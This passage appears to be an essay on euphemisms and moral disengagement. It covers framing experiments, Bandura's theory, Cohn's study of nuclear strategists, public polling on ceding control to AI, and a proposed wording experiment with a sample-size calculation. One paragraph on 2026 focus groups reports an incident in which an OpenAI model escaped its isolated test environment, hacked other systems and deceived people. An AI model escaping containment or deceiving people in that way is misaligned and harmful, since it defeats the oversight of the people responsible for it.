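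Flusberg and colleagues argue that people choose their words for reasons, so it is rational to treat the choice as information. In one experiment, people who knew little about basketball rated a player more highly when they read that he made 60% of his free throws than when they read that he missed 40%. Basketball fans gave the same rating either way because they knew that 60% is poor. The others took the wording as a hint about whether the number was good.

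Other results are harder to explain this way. Doctors choosing between treatments can be swayed by whether the figures give survival or death rates, although they know that a 90% survival rate means a 10% death rate. Framing effects also often shrink or disappear when people have to explain their reasoning before they decide, which should make little difference if they were already drawing a careful inference from the wording.

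The two explanations are sometimes hard to tell apart. *Semantic prosody* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2023) discusses words that sound neutral but usually appear with negative ones. People are more likely to guess that "endocrination", a made-up medical outcome, is bad if something "caused" it than if something "produced" it. English speakers do mostly use "cause" for bad things, so the guess is reasonable for someone who has never heard of endocrination, though it looks like a bias because the two verbs mean nearly the same thing. Relying on the verb would be a mistake for someone who already knew what the outcome was.

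That is why the fourth of Walker's studies is important. If a mild word works by making people picture a milder act, a full description should remove its effect, because everyone will then picture the same act. Suppose that a reader would rate killing the gunman 9 out of 10 for severity and capturing him 3. The reader thinks there is a 70% chance that "neutralized" means killed, and so gives a rating of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2. That is 1.8 points below the rating for "killed", without any bias. The reader then learns that the gunman died. The numbers are invented, but they show what each explanation predicts:

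| Why the ratings differ | Difference with the word alone | Difference once readers know he died |
|---|---|---|
| Readers picture a milder act | 1.8 | 0 |
| The word makes the same act seem less bad | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 1.8 | Between 0 and 1.8 |

Walker and his co-authors found the third pattern. Their experiment can't establish that the part of the effect that disappeared was inference or that the part that remained was bias, though both are natural conclusions.

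Extra detail could weaken a bias as well as an inference. A single word is a smaller part of a full paragraph than of a one-line statement, so its emotional pull might fade even if nobody had misunderstood the act. The effect that remained could also be partly inference, because no description is complete. A reader who knows that the gunman died may still take "neutralized" to mean that the killing was lawful or that he was about to shoot. Some participants probably skimmed the details too.

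Stanley and Neck ran a stricter test by translating the euphemisms back, telling people directly that the soft label and the plain one refer to the same thing. Some of the effect remained here too, and they concluded that people had not adjusted their judgments enough. This is fairly good evidence of bias, though one could argue that a reader who sees the same act called both a "facilitating payment" and a "bribe" might reasonably take it for a minor bribe.

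Researchers could rule out most of these inferences by telling participants that a computer had picked the word at random, so that it carried no information about the act or the speaker's opinion of it. Psychologists have used this method to study first impressions. People think better of someone when a list of that person's traits begins with a good one, and the effect persisted when participants knew that a computer had shuffled the list. If euphemisms still changed people's judgments when they knew the wording was random, it would be much harder to argue that they were only drawing inferences.

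Even if the objection is entirely right, it justifies only the listeners' inference, not the speaker's choice of word. Listeners can infer a milder act from a milder word only if they assume the speaker chose the word because it fits. A speaker who knows the act was worse exploits that assumption. Whether or not the objection is right, people who hear only the milder word judge the act more leniently than they would if they knew the facts, which is enough to make the word a euphemism under the five-question test.

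The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people are only missing information, a journalist can quote an official's euphemism and then explain what it means. If the word also influences people regardless of what they know, explaining it afterward won't fully undo that influence, so the journalist should describe the act in plain words before quoting the official.

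## How softer wording affects the people who use it

The participants in Walker's experiments only judged what other people had done. An official who writes "enhanced interrogation" in a memo may be about to order it, and the mild phrase could make the order easier to give. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that euphemisms have this effect on the people who use them. A few experiments have tested whether changing the name of an activity changes how people behave.

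### How people switch off self-censure

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) begins with how people normally restrain themselves. As they grow up, they adopt moral standards. They monitor their own conduct, compare it with those standards, and approve of themselves or condemn themselves. Most of the restraint happens in advance. Someone tempted to steal from a colleague expects to feel ashamed afterwards, and so doesn't steal.

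This restraint works only if something activates it. Two people with the same standards can therefore behave very differently, and a decent person can do something cruel without giving up any moral belief. Bandura's example is military training, which he thinks teaches recruits to see killing in war as right without changing their standards or making them more aggressive by nature.

Albert Bandura listed eight mechanisms that can stop people from censuring themselves for a harmful act: justifying it morally, describing it in euphemisms, comparing it with something worse, shifting responsibility onto an authority, spreading responsibility through a group, ignoring or distorting the consequences, dehumanizing the victims, and blaming them. He thought the first three were the most powerful set when combined, because someone who sees a harmful act as noble can be proud of it.

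Euphemistic labelling can take several forms. Some terms leave out the unpleasant part of an act, as when a bombing mission "services the target" and the dead civilians are "collateral damage". Others come from a respectable activity, as when officials in the Nixon administration called a criminal conspiracy a "game plan" and the conspirators "team players". A speaker can also leave out the person who acted, so that the harm seems to have happened by itself. Bandura quotes a driver who told the police that a telephone pole "was approaching" and hit his car as he tried to swerve out of its way.

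Bandura thought that even with softer wording, considerate people become cruel only gradually. They start with something they can tolerate, feel less bad each time, and go further. One prison guard helped with 126 executions by strapping the prisoners' legs to the chair. At first he thought about it after he got home, but in the end "it was just another job". He was paid an extra $35 for each execution, which he called a lot of money for "baby-sitting".

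The guard's story illustrates the theory but can't be used to test it, because he also told himself that he wasn't the executioner, and the state had authorized everything he did. The word "baby-sitting" may have helped him carry on, or it may have been a grim joke about a job he was already used to.

### Experiments in which a name changed behaviour

Bandura cited a 1975 experiment by Ed Diener and four co-authors as evidence that labels affect conduct. They gave people a chance to be aggressive, and the instructions presented this as a game to only some of them. In Bandura's summary, people behave "much more cruelly" when aggression has a harmless name.

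But the word "game" also conveys information. People who play a game have usually agreed to it and don't expect to get badly hurt. The participants could reasonably have thought the other person didn't mind, in which case their consciences were working normally.

The same year, Bandura and two colleagues varied the description of the victims instead. Participants supervised a group of problem-solvers and could punish poor work with electric shocks, although nobody received any. They chose stronger shocks when they had heard the group described as animal-like than when they had heard it described in humane terms. This is good evidence that words can change conduct, but the words were insults, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a mild name for a harmful act.

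The best-known experiments on names use the prisoner's dilemma. In it, each of two players earns more by defecting (acting selfishly) whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had American students play seven rounds for real money. They called the game the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The rules were identical, but students cooperated about two-thirds of the time under the first name and about one-third of the time under the second.

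The researchers also asked people who knew the players' reputations to predict how they would play. These people greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and the players they expected to cooperate did so no more often than those they expected to defect. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, gave similar results.

Later experiments have had less consistent results. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews eleven experiments on the names of games, including the one by Liberman and her co-authors. The table shows the five that compared "Community" with a financial name and for which the review gives the size of the difference.

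| Name compared with "Community" | Year | Participants | Extra cooperation under "Community" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street | 2004 | 48 | 34.6 |
| Stock Exchange | 2009 | 93 | −0.5 |
| Stock Market | 2012 | 448 | 18.5 |
| Banker | 2015 | 52 | −8.9 |
| Stock Exchange | 2020 | 204 | 10.7 |

The effect was largest in the smallest experiment, where chance has the most influence. The effect in the largest experiment was about half that size, which would still matter a great deal in real life. But in two of the five experiments, people cooperated slightly less under the "Community" wording.

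The same paper reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each player had 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player who contributed one point got back only 0.4. A selfish player would contribute nothing, although everyone would end up with 32 points if all four contributed everything. The game was called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The name made no reliable difference when people made a single decision, but over ten rounds they contributed more when it was the "Community Game".

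### Whether names change values or expectations

The name "Community" could make someone cooperate by making them care more about the other player or by making them expect the other player to cooperate. Tore Ellingsen and his co-authors, who ran the 2012 experiment in the table, separated these explanations by using two other versions of the game. In one, only one of the two players controlled her own action. In the other, the players moved one after the other, so the second already knew what the first had done. If the name made people care more, it should have worked in these versions too, but its effect disappeared. Ellingsen and his co-authors concluded that names help people coordinate by changing what they expect of one another.

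Other experiments support this conclusion. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, used a game in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. The person dividing the money didn't have to predict what the other would do, and the game's name had no detectable effect. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game was called "Wall Street" than "Community", the opposite of the usual result. But this difference also disappeared once the researchers accounted for what the players expected.

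These results make it harder to use the game experiments to support Bandura. A player who defects because she expects the other player to defect is protecting herself and may be just as conscientious as before.

One result from Zurich fits Bandura's theory better. Before the games, the researchers measured how much each person cared about other people's earnings. In the "Community Game", those who cared more tended to contribute more. In the "Wall Street Game", this link was much weaker, as if the name had led people to set their values aside, which is roughly what Bandura meant by disengagement. Only 48 people played under each of these names, so the result needs to be repeated with more people.

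If names work mainly through expectations, a soft word should have the most effect when a whole profession shares it. Suppose everyone in a sales department calls overcharging customers "revenue optimization". A new salesperson learns that her colleagues overcharge and probably won't support her if she objects. She may go along with it even though she still thinks it is wrong. Similarly, if AI researchers all call ceding control to AI systems "the transition", each may assume that the others intend to go ahead and that refusing alone would achieve nothing.

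In that case, one researcher using blunter words in private would do little good. A director who used them at a staff meeting could have more effect, because everyone present would know that the others had heard them too.

### A year among nuclear strategists

In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn, a college teacher, attended a two-week workshop run by experts on nuclear strategy. She then spent a year among them to find out how they could discuss nuclear war so calmly. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), Cohn writes that she liked many of these men and found them funny, intelligent and decent.

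The nuclear strategists Cohn studied spoke of "clean bombs", which release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation, and of "countervalue attacks", which meant attacks on cities. Cohn learned the language and was surprised to find it fun to use terms like "slick'ems" for submarine-launched cruise missiles. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her. She could discuss the weapons for days without once thinking about the people they would burn to death.

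She also tried asking her questions in plain English. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed her questions were, and she soon gave up. The experts' closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to the balance of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist and lost the experts' respect. So even someone who saw through the euphemisms had a strong reason to use them.

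Their theories left people out too. Cohn quotes an analysis of a world in which each American and Soviet missile carries one warhead, and it takes about two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. An attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while the other side still has 500. The analysis concludes, "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion makes sense only if missiles are all that matters, because the country that is supposedly better off has just been hit by a thousand nuclear warheads.

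Cohn therefore doubted that making strategists say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would help much. They would still be using a theory that counted only weapons. She also came to suspect that the language was mostly a "gloss" on decisions that governments had made for other reasons.

Inventors were using family words for dangerous machines long before Moravec wrote about mind children. In 1952, the physicist Edward Teller reported the successful test of a hydrogen bomb in a telegram that read "It's a boy". Cohn cautions that such images don't necessarily reveal a speaker's motives.

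Her study is one person's account of her own mind, and things other than the language could have changed her. The workshop put her up in luxury, paid her well and seated her at lunch with prominent political figures. People also get used to frightening subjects that they discuss every day, whatever words they use. The change was incomplete, too, because she still occasionally noticed what she was doing and was horrified. But she arrived with strong objections to nuclear weapons and was wary of euphemisms, so it is striking that she changed at all. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, Larkin (2025) credits the study with shaping her own career as a nuclear scholar and considers its relevance today.

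For days at a time, Cohn forgot her moral objections rather than reasoning her way past them. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, describe something similar in business. They think that people deceive themselves through an "internal con game" and then lose sight of the ethical side of a decision. A manager may then see only a question about costs or deadlines. They list euphemisms among the things that make this self-deception easier, along with the tendency to slide into wrongdoing by small steps.

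They expect ordinary ethics training to have little effect, because it doesn't deal with self-deception. A manager who has learned that bribery is wrong will not apply the lesson to a payment she doesn't see as a bribe.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, gives the example of people who say they didn't bribe anyone but just "greased the wheels". Anyone who says this has thought of the word "bribe" and is denying that it applies, so the example fits Bandura's idea of excusing an act better than it fits failing to notice it. A clearer case of fading would be a manager who approves a "facilitation fee" along with the freight charges and never thinks of bribery.

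### Whether the words come first

Much of the research on moral disengagement relies on questionnaires. In one published in 1996, Bandura and his colleagues asked children whether they agreed with statements such as that taking someone's bicycle without permission is just "borrowing it". Children who agreed with more of these statements also tended to be more aggressive and to break more rules. This correlation doesn't show that the excuses cause the behavior. Children who already steal have a reason to call it borrowing, and friends who steal could have taught them both to steal and to excuse it.

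The questionnaire also can't show that labelling has an effect of its own. Children who accepted one kind of excuse tended to accept the others, so the researchers combined the answers about all eight mechanisms into a single score. A child who agrees with the statement about the bicycle may think that taking bicycles is fine, whatever anyone calls it. To find out whether the word matters, researchers have to change the word and keep the act the same, as in the game experiments.

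People may choose softer words after they have already decided what to do. Insurance Journal's *How People Rationalize Bad Choices* (2019) reports experiments by Detert, Martin and their colleagues, who found that the more people stood to gain, the more likely they were to excuse breaking their own standards. People often change their language at this point too. Employees of the bank Wells Fargo who opened fake accounts called it "gaming" rather than "fraud". In this account, the temptation comes first and the euphemism is part of the excuse. Cohn's remark that the strategists' language was a gloss on earlier decisions suggests the same order.

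But one person's excuse can spread before the next person decides what to do. The first employee to open a fake account may have done it for the money and found a word for it later. Someone who joined the same branch a year afterwards could have heard about "gaming" in her first week, before she had done anything wrong, so the word could be part of why she opened fake accounts too.

Investigators could use a company's emails to check whether a soft term led people to adopt a practice. If the term appears only after the practice is widespread, it can't have started the practice. It might still have helped draw more people into the practice, which would be more likely if the practice spread faster in branches that used the term than in similar branches that didn't.

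### What AI developers say in public and in private

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes his resignation statement, where he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He said he heard the same people express fear in private.

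If Coxon is right, these people are still aware of the danger, and they choose mild words for outsiders but use plainer ones with colleagues. In ethical fading, by contrast, the danger would disappear from their private conversations too. The AI company employee who told Teslo he feared that everyone might die was also still aware of the danger.

Coxon's remark is one former employee's account. Coxon had just resigned in protest, and the remark includes no names or examples of the phrasing. An executive who wants to "sound sensible" also may not want to mislead. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might speak calmly because journalists would otherwise dismiss the warning.

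People who choose their words for an audience can also come to believe them. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students do a very boring task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Afterwards, the students paid $1 said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 persuaded themselves that what they had said was partly true.

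If this applies to AI companies, the executives may be the least likely to believe their own reassurances. An executive with a fortune in company shares knows he has a financial reason to be reassuring, and can stay frightened in private. A junior researcher who repeats the same phrases to her friends, with nothing obvious to gain, may be more likely to start believing them.

Asking the speakers would not settle the matter, because people can be sincerely wrong about themselves. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes a study in which people heard a voice and had to say whether it was their own. Their answers depended partly on how they felt about themselves at the time.

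Better evidence would come from comparing what a person said in public and in private at about the same time. Lawsuits sometimes make internal messages public. If an executive told a newspaper about "managing the transition" and told a colleague the same week that the company might lose control of its models, the mild wording was for outsiders. If he used mild words with both, he might be deceiving himself or might honestly believe that the danger is small.

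To separate those two possibilities, researchers could anonymously survey people when they join an AI company and again a year later, asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. They could ask equally well-informed researchers who work elsewhere the same question at the same times. If the employees became calmer and the others didn't, although both groups had seen the same evidence, something about the job would have changed the employees' minds. It could be the vocabulary, but it could also be the salary or optimistic colleagues.

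To test the effect of the vocabulary separately, researchers could give AI developers the same report on a model's safety problems and randomly assign half to summarize it in soft terms and half in plain ones. Each developer would then decide alone and in secret whether to delay the model's release, because otherwise the wording might affect them only through what they expected their colleagues to do. If those who had written in soft terms approved the release more often, that would be good evidence that such terms affect the people who use them as well as outsiders.

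## Whether the findings apply to words about AI control

Psychologists have compared mild and harsh words for torture, bribery and killing. Apparently nobody has published a similar experiment on ceding control to AI, such as one that describes the same handover, takeover or succession in softer words to some people and blunter words to others, or one that compares "cage" with "safety limit". Existing experiments on AI have varied other words or the facts, and changing the facts has made more difference.

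### The nearest experiments

The nearest test concerns anthropomorphic language, which describes AI systems as if they were people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people in the US seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants rated statements about losing control, such as the claim that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems.

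The wording made little or no difference. On twelve of the thirteen measures of opinion, including the one about losing control, the results favoured no effect. Another 97 people read articles that warned of AI's dangers, including one that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

But even the warnings did not clearly change opinions about losing control. If a comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't reliably shift those opinions, we can't infer much when subtler wording also fails to shift them. Anthropomorphic words also aren't euphemisms. "Think" and "captive" make a language model sound more like a person, but they don't make a transfer of power sound milder.

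Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, humanlike descriptions of AI products did not change how much people trusted the products overall. The other compared the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" for AI in cars and found no overall effect.

The metaphors people use for AI are only weakly related to their attitudes toward it. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and her co-authors collected metaphors for AI from the public. Age, other personal details and use of AI together explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI, and their metaphors explained another 3%. People who thought of AI as a friend, a teacher or a god tended to trust it more. They may have chosen these metaphors because they already trusted AI, so the 3% doesn't show that metaphors create trust.

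Facts had a much larger effect in an experiment from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Participants imagined working for a technology company whose most advanced AI model had come to seem conscious to them. The description either mentioned safeguards, said there were none, or omitted the topic.

| What the description said | Members of the public in support |
|---|---|
| There are safeguards | 48% |
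| Nothing about safeguards | 42% |
| There are no safeguards | 21% |

People who heard nothing about safeguards responded almost as if they had been promised some. A company without safeguards could therefore have doubled its support by not mentioning that it had none. This is the best evidence that leaving one of the five questions unanswered can make an AI project easier to accept. However, the project was not a transfer of power, and some participants may have wanted the safeguards for the model's sake.

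*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) comes closer to the invented minister's plan. Its participants read about a government that used AI for decisions on taxes, welfare or bail. Every description mentioned the system's benefits, but some added the risk that people could not assess the decisions, could not contest them, or would come to depend on the system. Trust in government and people's sense of control both fell sharply when the description included such a risk.

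Facts can also make people more sympathetic to AI systems. The 2021 review *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* cites an experiment in which people became more willing to give AI systems moral consideration after reading about other nonhuman entities that have legal personhood. No similar experiment seems to have tested the word "slavery".

### How ceding control differs from a slaughterhouse

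Most of the acts in the euphemism experiments were concrete, had already happened and were widely condemned. Readers can picture a slaughterhouse or a bribe, but nobody has seen a country give its government to AI, so someone who reads the word "handoff" has little other information about what it describes. In the earlier experiments, wording mattered more to people who had fewer details, which suggests it could matter more here.

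Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that people's views of AI risk can depend heavily on having something to picture. The consultancy Engagious played messages about AI to conservatives and liberals (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July the message relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August the message instead described a newly reported incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Both groups then found a future catastrophe plausible. The groups were small and the consultancy changed other parts of the message too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

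Plain words, like euphemisms, can be too abstract to worry people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about human extinction did worst in every demographic group, and warnings about jobs and children did best. "Permanent transfer of control" is plain but abstract, while "your vote will no longer affect your taxes" describes a loss people can imagine.

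Vagueness can also hurt the speaker. "Special needs" made people warier than "a disability" did, perhaps because they wondered what the needs were. Someone who distrusts AI companies might similarly hear "handoff" and imagine something worse than the speaker intends. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

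Strong opinions should also limit the effect of wording, as they did for Republicans in the experiments on metaphors for crime. Public argument should limit it too. Anyone who followed the dispute over the Axios report has heard the same idea called both a "handover" and a "surrender", so a third name would probably not change their mind much. Since most people did not follow the dispute, wording probably has the most influence on those who have barely thought about the subject, and they are also the least likely to hear an explanation of what the words mean.

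### What polls ask about giving AI control

Most Americans oppose ceding control when pollsters describe it fairly plainly. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies present as successes. Teslo reports the results in *Building an unpopular world* (2026), but gives the questions in her own words. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that asked about human control. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits.

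| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose | Who should make major decisions | 68% want humans to make all of them |
| Blue Rose | A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
| Blue Rose | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Blue Rose | Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| AP-NORC | Whether the US government should ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% call this "extremely" or "very" important |
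| Quinnipiac | Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% are very or somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute | Developing superhuman AI | 64% say never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

None of these questions used "handoff" or "transition", so we can't tell from the polls whether softer words would have raised support. The results do suggest that if a politician proposed AI rule in plain terms, most voters would initially oppose it.

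Wording could explain some of the differences between results. The second and third Blue Rose questions are about nearly the same thing, and the same people answered both, yet the results differ by eight points. People may find it easier to view a future negatively than to say they would refuse to live in it. The two questions may also have offered different answer choices.

The answer options probably explain a larger gap. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. People who wanted AI to slow down could not choose that in the Blue Rose poll, which asked only whether they would push the button. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. However,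 the Blue Rose poll is more recent than the other two, so opinion may also have changed.

Adding a condition can have a similar effect. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll includes people who would accept superintelligent AI once scientists agreed it was safe. These people might not call themselves opponents.

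In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities tried to measure the effect of wording by repeating YouGov's question about a pause on some AI research. It found 51% support, whereas YouGov had found 58% to 61% across its own versions. Rethink Priorities attributed the gap partly to its more neutral wording, but different people answered the two polls, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from wording.

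Older surveys are even harder to compare. The 2021 review found that agreement with statements favourable to moral consideration for future AI ranged from 9.4% to 70% across surveys. These used different questions in different countries, and one sampled members of the World Transhumanist Association, who could be expected to agree.

A campaigner could make the public look eager or alarmed about AI by choosing which question to ask. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 65.9% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", and 59.4% agreed that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". These figures add up to 125.3%, so at least a quarter of people must have agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably do so, since both could happen.

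*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that usually defends the technology industry, accused Blue Rose Research of asking a loaded question in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). The question made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs, leaving no option for anyone who thought AI could benefit both. ITIF also complained that the report emphasized the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful over a nearly even split on AI's future in general. The first complaint is fair. The second matters less here, because someone who is optimistic about AI in general may still not want it to govern. Neither complaint shows that the later poll's questions were loaded.

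The AP-NORC question has a different weakness, because "human control" can mean many things. The 80% could include both people who want humans to approve every decision and people who just want an off-switch. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) used better questions, about who should make particular decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner. People could choose intermediate answers, including a human who decides with AI assistance and an AI system that decides under human oversight. Far fewer people chose an AI system under human oversight after the boom than before it, except for hiring, where the share rose from about 18% to 20%.

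### Other reasons people might not resist

These polls also cast doubt on whether public resistance is low. If euphemisms were meant to win Americans over to AI rule, they haven't succeeded. They could still have kept opposition from being stronger, or made people less inclined to act on it, since telling a pollster you would push a button is much easier than joining a protest.

Low resistance is more obvious among people who build AI, but euphemisms don't explain it well, because these people know what the words refer to. They may instead believe that nobody can prevent the outcome, which Ball blamed for the industry's "silent consensus". The employee who told Teslo that humanity would end up under an AI God also said of superintelligence that "we cannot stop" it at this point. He was already describing the future in harsh terms, so harsher ones would hardly have changed his mind, though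 evidence that governments could enforce a pause might have.

Competition between countries can have the same effect. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups worried that if the United States restrained itself, China would not. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so they weren't in favour of giving AI control, but they didn't want the United States to be the only country holding back.

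Another explanation is money. Qureshi summarizes an interview with Jasmine Sun, a writer who has asked many AI researchers about their motives. Some want to secure their own future because they expect AI to leave most people in a "permanent underclass". A researcher who believes this has a strong reason to stay at an AI company whatever anyone calls its plans, and hearing them described plainly may make that researcher more determined to stay.

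Finally, some people support ceding control to AI. Sun found a few who hope that machines will run things, and several advocates state their views plainly. Bentham's Bulldog argues for disempowering humans, and Ginevra Lily Davis writes in her essay "The Silicon Man" that "man evolved to mine the silicon". People who can say this in public don't seem to need a euphemism to feel comfortable with it.

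Others are blunt about outcomes they don't celebrate. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, told an interviewer that AI would make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said. The interview spread widely online, but that doesn't clearly show that plain words provoke resistance. Lin also said that he lived in a bubble and wouldn't meet the angry people, and that remark could have drawn just as much attention.

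Wording could still have an effect alongside these explanations. "The AI transition" may help spread the belief that the change is inevitable, and someone with a financial interest has a reason to choose the phrase. Researchers would have to change only the wording to find out how much it contributes.

### An experiment on "handoff" and "surrender"

Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same short scenario with one phrase changed. For example:

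"Congress is considering a [handoff / permanent transfer of control / surrender] of some government decisions to AI systems. Do you support or oppose this?"

Half the people in each group would also get answers to the five questions. The researchers could adapt the answers from the plain version of the invented minister's plan, replacing the cabinet with Congress.

Researchers have assigned AI terms at random before. In a 2018 survey, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked people which of ten applications used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with each respondent seeing only one of the four terms.

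Using three phrases would help to show why support differs, if it does. If "handoff" won more support than "permanent transfer of control", the mild word would be raising support. If those two did equally well and only "surrender" did worse, the harsh word would be lowering it.

"Permanent" complicates the comparison because it means that people can't take control back, which is the subject of the fourth question, while "handoff" leaves this open. In the short version, people might prefer a handoff only because they assume it is reversible. In the full version, everyone learns that it isn't, so any remaining difference would be harder to explain as a reasonable inference. The researchers could also ask participants afterward whether they thought the plan could be undone.

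The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose support is around 30%, a reasonable guess given that 68% of Americans want humans to make all major decisions, and that the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points between two phrases. The number of people needed for each phrase is

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected support, 0.30, and *d* is the difference to detect, 0.05. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference when the phrases really have the same effect. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means that if the true difference is five points, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is

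2 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,317

or about 1,300 people per phrase. For comparison, Hou and her colleagues had about 360 people for each of their two wordings. With a yes-or-no question, groups of that size would reliably reveal only a difference of about ten points, although their method of measuring each person's change in opinion is more sensitive than that.

The total depends on what the researchers want to learn:

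| Aim | People per group | Total for six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the phrases, combining the short and full versions | 650 | 3,900 |
| Compare the phrases separately in each version | 1,300 | 7,900 |
| Find out whether the full version shrinks the gap between two phrases by five points | 2,600 | 15,800 |

The third aim needs twice as many people as the second because it compares two uncertain gaps. It is also the most useful, since it would show whether explaining a handoff is enough to undo the effect of the word. If researchers had the resources for only the first aim, they should still include both versions.

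Comparing every pair of phrases would also give the researchers three chances of a false alarm instead of one. A common remedy is to divide the 5% risk by three, which raises the sample needed per phrase from about 1,300 to about 1,760. To save money, the researchers could decide in advance that the comparison between "handoff" and "permanent transfer of control" matters most and treat the others as exploratory.

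The experiment could also test whether participants act on their opinions, for instance by offering to send each participant's view to their member of Congress. People usually encounter a political phrase more than once, so the researchers could send some participants weekly news summaries that use the same phrase for two months, then ask the question again. Hou and her colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may matter even where a single reading does not. If "handoff" had no effect after two months either, critics would need another explanation for why people accept ceding control to AI systems.
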